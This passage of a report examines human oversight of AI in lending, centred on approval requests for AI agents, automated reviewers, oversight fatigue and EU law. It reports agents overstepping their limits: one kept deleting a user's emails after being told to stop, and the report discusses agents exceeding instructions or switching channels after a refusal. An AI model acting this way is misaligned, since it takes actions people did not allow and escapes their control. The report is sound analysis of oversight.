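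- "Wrong data": the lender corrects the record and looks for the same fault in other files.
- "Disagree with policy": the case goes to whoever sets the policy, and the lender doesn't train on it.

A busy reviewer may pick whichever code is at the top of the list, and one who dislikes an applicant is unlikely to say so. The lender therefore needs answers that don't come from its ordinary reviews. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify human decisions or checking what happened later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists data from outside the system among the controls on feedback bias. The lender could have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of files without seeing the model's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. It should keep part of this sample out of training and use it to test new models.

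Independent labelling shows what a careful expert would have decided, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find that out, the lender could approve a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. Some would default, which would lose the lender money and hurt the borrowers, so it should include only people who appear able to afford the loan. The results would reveal little about applicants far below the cut-off.

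Assigning files to officers at random costs much less. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that one decision-maker might have accepted someone another turned down. Comparing strict and lenient officers can therefore reveal something about borderline applicants, though not about those every officer would refuse.

Here is what the main measures might cost the lender.

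| Measure | Assumption | Extra hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal and expert reviewers | 200 files need a second reader for 18 minutes | 60 |
| Reason code on every file | Ten seconds for each of 10,000 files | 28 |
| Independent labelling | 100 random files at 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Policy meeting | Five people for two hours | 10 |

The total is 148 hours, or €7,400 at €50 an hour. If an error costs €500 on average, these measures would pay for themselves by preventing 15 errors a month. One round of careless retraining added 158 errors to the very good model above, so the expense looks reasonable for a lender that retrains on reviewers' decisions. If reviewers took these hours from their existing 1,000, they would have 15% less time for applicants' files.

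A lender that can adopt only one measure should probably choose independent labelling, because it can reveal errors that reviewers miss or misreport. It is slow, because a hundred files a month would contain about five wrong recommendations, and the lender would need a year to collect 60. A lender that never trains on its reviewers' decisions needs reason codes less, although they would still help it find faults in its data and policies.

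The policy meeting deals with disagreements that officers cannot settle by reviewing individual files. Suppose an officer thinks the cut-off is too harsh on self-employed people. If she overrides 40 refusals, she helps only the 40 applicants who happened to reach her, whereas if she persuades the manager at the meeting, the change applies to everyone. *Society-in-the-Loop* similarly argues that one person can oversee a system whose goal nobody disputes, such as landing a plane safely, but that trade-offs between competing interests need the agreement of the people affected. The lender could therefore invite a consumer group to the meeting, since applicants' interests may differ from those of both officers and managers.

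Until the policy changes, the officer must apply it unless it is unlawful. The lender will then refuse some self-employed applicants in March under a cut-off that it abandons in April. It can limit the harm by reopening their files, which are easy to find if the officer marked them with the "disagree with policy" code.

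## Human approval of actions by AI agents

So far the lender's model has produced scores and letters, and people or ordinary software have done the rest. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, searching records or sending messages. Suppose an officer tells an agent to find refused applicants who would qualify under a new lending policy and invite them to reapply. The agent takes about a thousand actions to fulfil this one request. It searches the database, opens 600 files, lists 200 people, and drafts and sends an email to each of them.

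### One task, many steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all 50 steps of a task right only about 60% of the time.

Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. The agent might copy applicants' debts into its list because the task requires them, then save the list in its usual folder, which every clerk at the branch can open. To notice the problem, an officer approving each step would have to remember the first while judging the second.

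Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a task of 100 actions would still have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they cluster, and the lender's agent would take 200 of them in a row.

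Telling an agent to be careful doesn't guarantee that a person can intervene in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### What an approval request contains

An approval request pauses the agent until a person answers. A fixed rule can trigger the request. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. OpenAI's Codex asked for approval when an action would cross the boundary of its sandbox, an isolated workspace. An agent can also pause when no rule requires it, for example to let the person choose between two approaches.

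The person then needs to know what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval requests were uninformative, typically because they showed a command but not its effect on the files. The lender's officer might see "run send_batch.py" when she needs to see "email 200 people, 14 of whom have asked us not to contact them". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes that previews of an action's effects would improve decisions, but does not test this.

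Who wrote the description also matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company hides the agent's explanations from an automated reviewer because a persuasive one could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. Such explanations could mislead a human reviewer too. The lender could have ordinary software fill in the recipients, the data and the number of messages, and show the agent's reasons separately.

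Finally, an approval should have a clear scope. Under Anthropic's rules, a user who asks the agent to clean up old versions of some code hasn't authorised it to delete copies on a shared server, and approving one action doesn't approve similar ones later. Refusals need a clear scope too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that people be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, if the officer refuses one email, the agent might send the same message as a text.

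### One harmful request in a thousand

Suppose the officer receives 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. She sees a harmful request about every ten working days. In a year of 220 working days, she answers 22,000 requests, 22 of them harmful. If she spends a minute on each request, she spends 100 minutes a day on reviews, or nearly 17 hours for every harmful request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. At a 13.6% refusal rate, the officer would stop about three of the year's 22 harmful requests.

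The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the officer does. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But even if the officer caught harmful requests at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, she would still miss most of them.

Her review might still be worthwhile. Under the formula for weighing different errors, if a harmful action does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal, her review reduces total harm as long as she refuses harmful requests at least as often as harmless ones. This standard is very low and ignores the cost of her time, and merely meeting it would still leave the lender with most of the harm.

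### How people use approval requests

Most of the available usage data comes from Anthropic, which can observe its own products but not its competitors'. The survey by Salerno and colleagues is independent of the developers but relies on self-reports.

| What people do | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a request for permission | 93% in an earlier post, 97% in August 2026 | Anthropic; Anthropic |
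| Reject a plan | 39% | Anthropic |
| Start an interactive session with requests switched off | 25% of sessions | Anthropic |
| Let every action run without approval | About 20% of newer users' sessions, over 40% after 750 sessions | Anthropic |
| Interrupt the agent while it works | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic |
| Say they read requests carefully | 47.7% | Salerno and colleagues |
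| Say they approve by default | 20.6% | Salerno and colleagues |
| Say they have become less careful | 33.6% | Salerno and colleagues |

An approval rate of 97%, like a low override rate, doesn't establish that people have stopped reading. The experiment with testers is better evidence of that. People may reject plans simply because they prefer another approach, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

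Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. It acknowledges that these users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Software is unusually easy to supervise this way because a developer can test code before releasing it, but an officer who interrupts an agent after it has sent 40 invitations can't withdraw them.

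In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. An organisation could therefore ask for approval of fewer, more serious actions.

### Approving actions, plans, exceptions or limits

| Arrangement | What the officer decides | What can get past her |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Every search, file and email | A harmful request among hundreds of harmless ones |
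| The plan | Whether to search, list, draft and send in this way | A step that departs from the plan |
| Exceptions only | Actions that a rule or an automated check flags | Whatever the check passes |
| Limits set beforehand | What the agent may do, must ask about or must never do | A case nobody foresaw |

Approving a plan lets the officer see how steps such as the list of debts and the shared folder fit together, but the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The lender would need software that stops the agent if it departs from the plan.

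Asking for human approval only in exceptional cases is a form of deferral. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* describes how the IT company Cognizant uses legal, regulatory or ethical criteria to decide which of its agents' transactions need human sign-off, and lets the agents make more of the other decisions as it comes to trust them. An automated reviewer can also replace most requests for human approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions at the sandbox boundary.

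In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that this is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% would still get through. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

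How flagged actions are handled matters as much as how many the check flags. If the check blocked 89% of the officer's 22 harmful requests outright, it would stop about 20. If it passed those 20 to her for approval and she approved half, it would stop only about ten.

Yan compared three of these arrangements in a study of 113 US residents who don't work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated day in which an assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided on every action. Another decided only on those that an automated review escalated, which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

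| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Exceptions only | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead at the time they occurred.

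Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Participants also risked none of their own money or data. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited more people only for the group that could set its own rules. Even so, the study suggests that people who are allowed to set limits won't necessarily use them to decide what the assistant may do.

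### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires. The user must finish her own task while judging the safety and consequences of steps that appear faster than she can read them. She turns to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. She also loses practice as the agent does more of the work, an effect Bainbridge observed with earlier automation.

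Training an agent on human approvals can create a feedback loop. Suppose tired officers approve short, confident summaries more often than summaries that list risks. The agent will then produce more short, confident summaries, and later officers will have less information about the risks.

The evidence is strongest for fatigue. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions grew longer, though a break might have restored their attention. The paper's evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from studies of other kinds of automation, users' accounts of their own experience, and early research on the brain activity of people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures whether agents make people worse at oversight over months or years. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues give no measured example of it.

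The direction of causation is also uncertain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes that developers approve code they don't fully understand because supervision is demanding. But developers might also find supervision demanding because they don't understand the code.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate the documents a search engine returns but have to authorise an agent's actions, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't mean people can't adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code have changed how they supervise it, although nobody has shown that they now catch more harm.

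Their remedies include reviewing a finished batch of work, planting errors, enforcing breaks, and having people record their own view before they see the agent's. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to doubt that the last remedy works. It may be more useful to assign the review to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. An officer who wants her invitations out by Friday has a reason to click "approve", while a colleague without that deadline could check the recipients more calmly.

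### Moving human judgment before the task

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that humans do more of the work of oversight before the agent starts. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, the agent saves her little time. If she only reviews overall patterns, she may learn too late that it disclosed unpublished results.

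She therefore writes a "normative agenda", which sets out rules, constraints and values for the agent, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter to her. The agent works within this agenda, and she can intervene during the task on conditions she chose in advance. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the reasons the agent gave, and revises the agenda.

The agenda has to cover a person's broader purposes as well as individual actions. A self-driving car can brake correctly for every pedestrian and still ignore the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A human assistant learns such purposes through training and conversation, but Baum and colleagues argue that people need to make them explicit for an AI agent.

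They identify four places where this can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. At the lender, a manager might forget to exclude people who have opted out of marketing. A developer might turn "don't pressure applicants" into a limit of one email a week, which still allows a threatening email. The agent might break a limit, or nobody might read the logs.

The manager who sets an agent's agenda must answer for what it does even if she isn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This shifts attention away from whoever gave the final approval, the person Elish was concerned about. But if the manager set a sound limit and the agent ignored it, it would be unfair to blame her just because she must answer for the agent.

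The proposal is a philosophical account, and the paper reports no trial of it. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because it suggests that people find it hard to set limits that are both firm and narrow. In Yan's study, people mostly postponed their decisions by choosing "ask". In Anthropic's data, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules permitted nearly anything.

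Neither source tested the cycle of inspection and revision that Baum and colleagues consider essential. Yan's participants wrote four broad rules only once, and a rule about "spending money" covered both a taxi they had requested and an airport lounge pass they hadn't. A rule such as "buy only what I have named" would separate the two. Before relying on its limits, the lender could check which actions in last month's tasks they would have stopped.

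### The three jobs in one approval

Suppose the agent is processing the physiotherapist's application and asks to email her employer to confirm her parental leave. The legal questions are whether the lender may contact the employer without her permission and whether this officer has the authority to approve it. The officer may also know that the clinic has just been sold and that its old address now belongs to another company. The physiotherapist might prefer to provide the letter herself. An "approve" button doesn't distinguish between these issues, so the officer could consider one and overlook the others.

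When people interrupt agents or agents stop to ask something, the exchanges seem to concern expert knowledge and preferences more often than authorisation, at least in software work. Anthropic used its Claude model to sort the reasons for stops and interruptions in Claude Code. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). When the agent stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval in 11%.

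Developers can use such exchanges to teach an agent what its user wants. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a research system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when to ask for more input. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since people may approve out of fatigue. A system that learned from a tired officer's approvals could stop sending her requests about emails because it had inferred that she didn't want them.

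A correction is more useful when it includes a reason. "Don't email this clinic, it has been sold" applies to one address, while "never contact an employer without the applicant's permission" applies to every file. The lender should enforce the second in software, because it concerns the law and shouldn't depend on what the agent has learned about one officer's habits.

### How EU law applies to agents

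The EU AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents nevertheless fit the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for varying levels of autonomy. The obligations that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, what it does and whose rights it affects, so they can differ greatly between two agents built on the same model.

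| Agent | What it does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks CVs | High-risk |
| Finance | Processes invoices and payments | High-risk if it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Customer service | Answers questions and issues refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency duties, with product-security law in some cases |

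The legal position of the lender's invitation agent could change during a single task. Finding addresses and sending emails may raise mainly privacy questions, but judging which refused applicants now qualify for a loan comes close to assessing their creditworthiness. If a developer later gives the agent a tool for calculating scores, its legal position could also change, even with the same model.

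For this reason, Nannini and colleagues say that a provider's first task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is a legal analysis, not a ruling. Such drift makes human oversight difficult because a reviewer can't understand a system's limitations, as Article 14 requires, if they have changed since she was trained and nobody knows how.

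The analysis dates from April 2026, before the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. At the time, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so providers had to work out how oversight rules apply to a chain of actions. For example, pressing a stop button doesn't recall the emails an agent has already sent.

Approving individual actions may not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR either. Suppose an officer approves the agent's requests to open a file, calculate a score and send a refusal, but never considers whether the refusal is right. A court could still find that the agent made the decision alone. The lender's inventory should therefore mark which actions amount to decisions about a person, so that the officer reviews the applicant's case before approving them.
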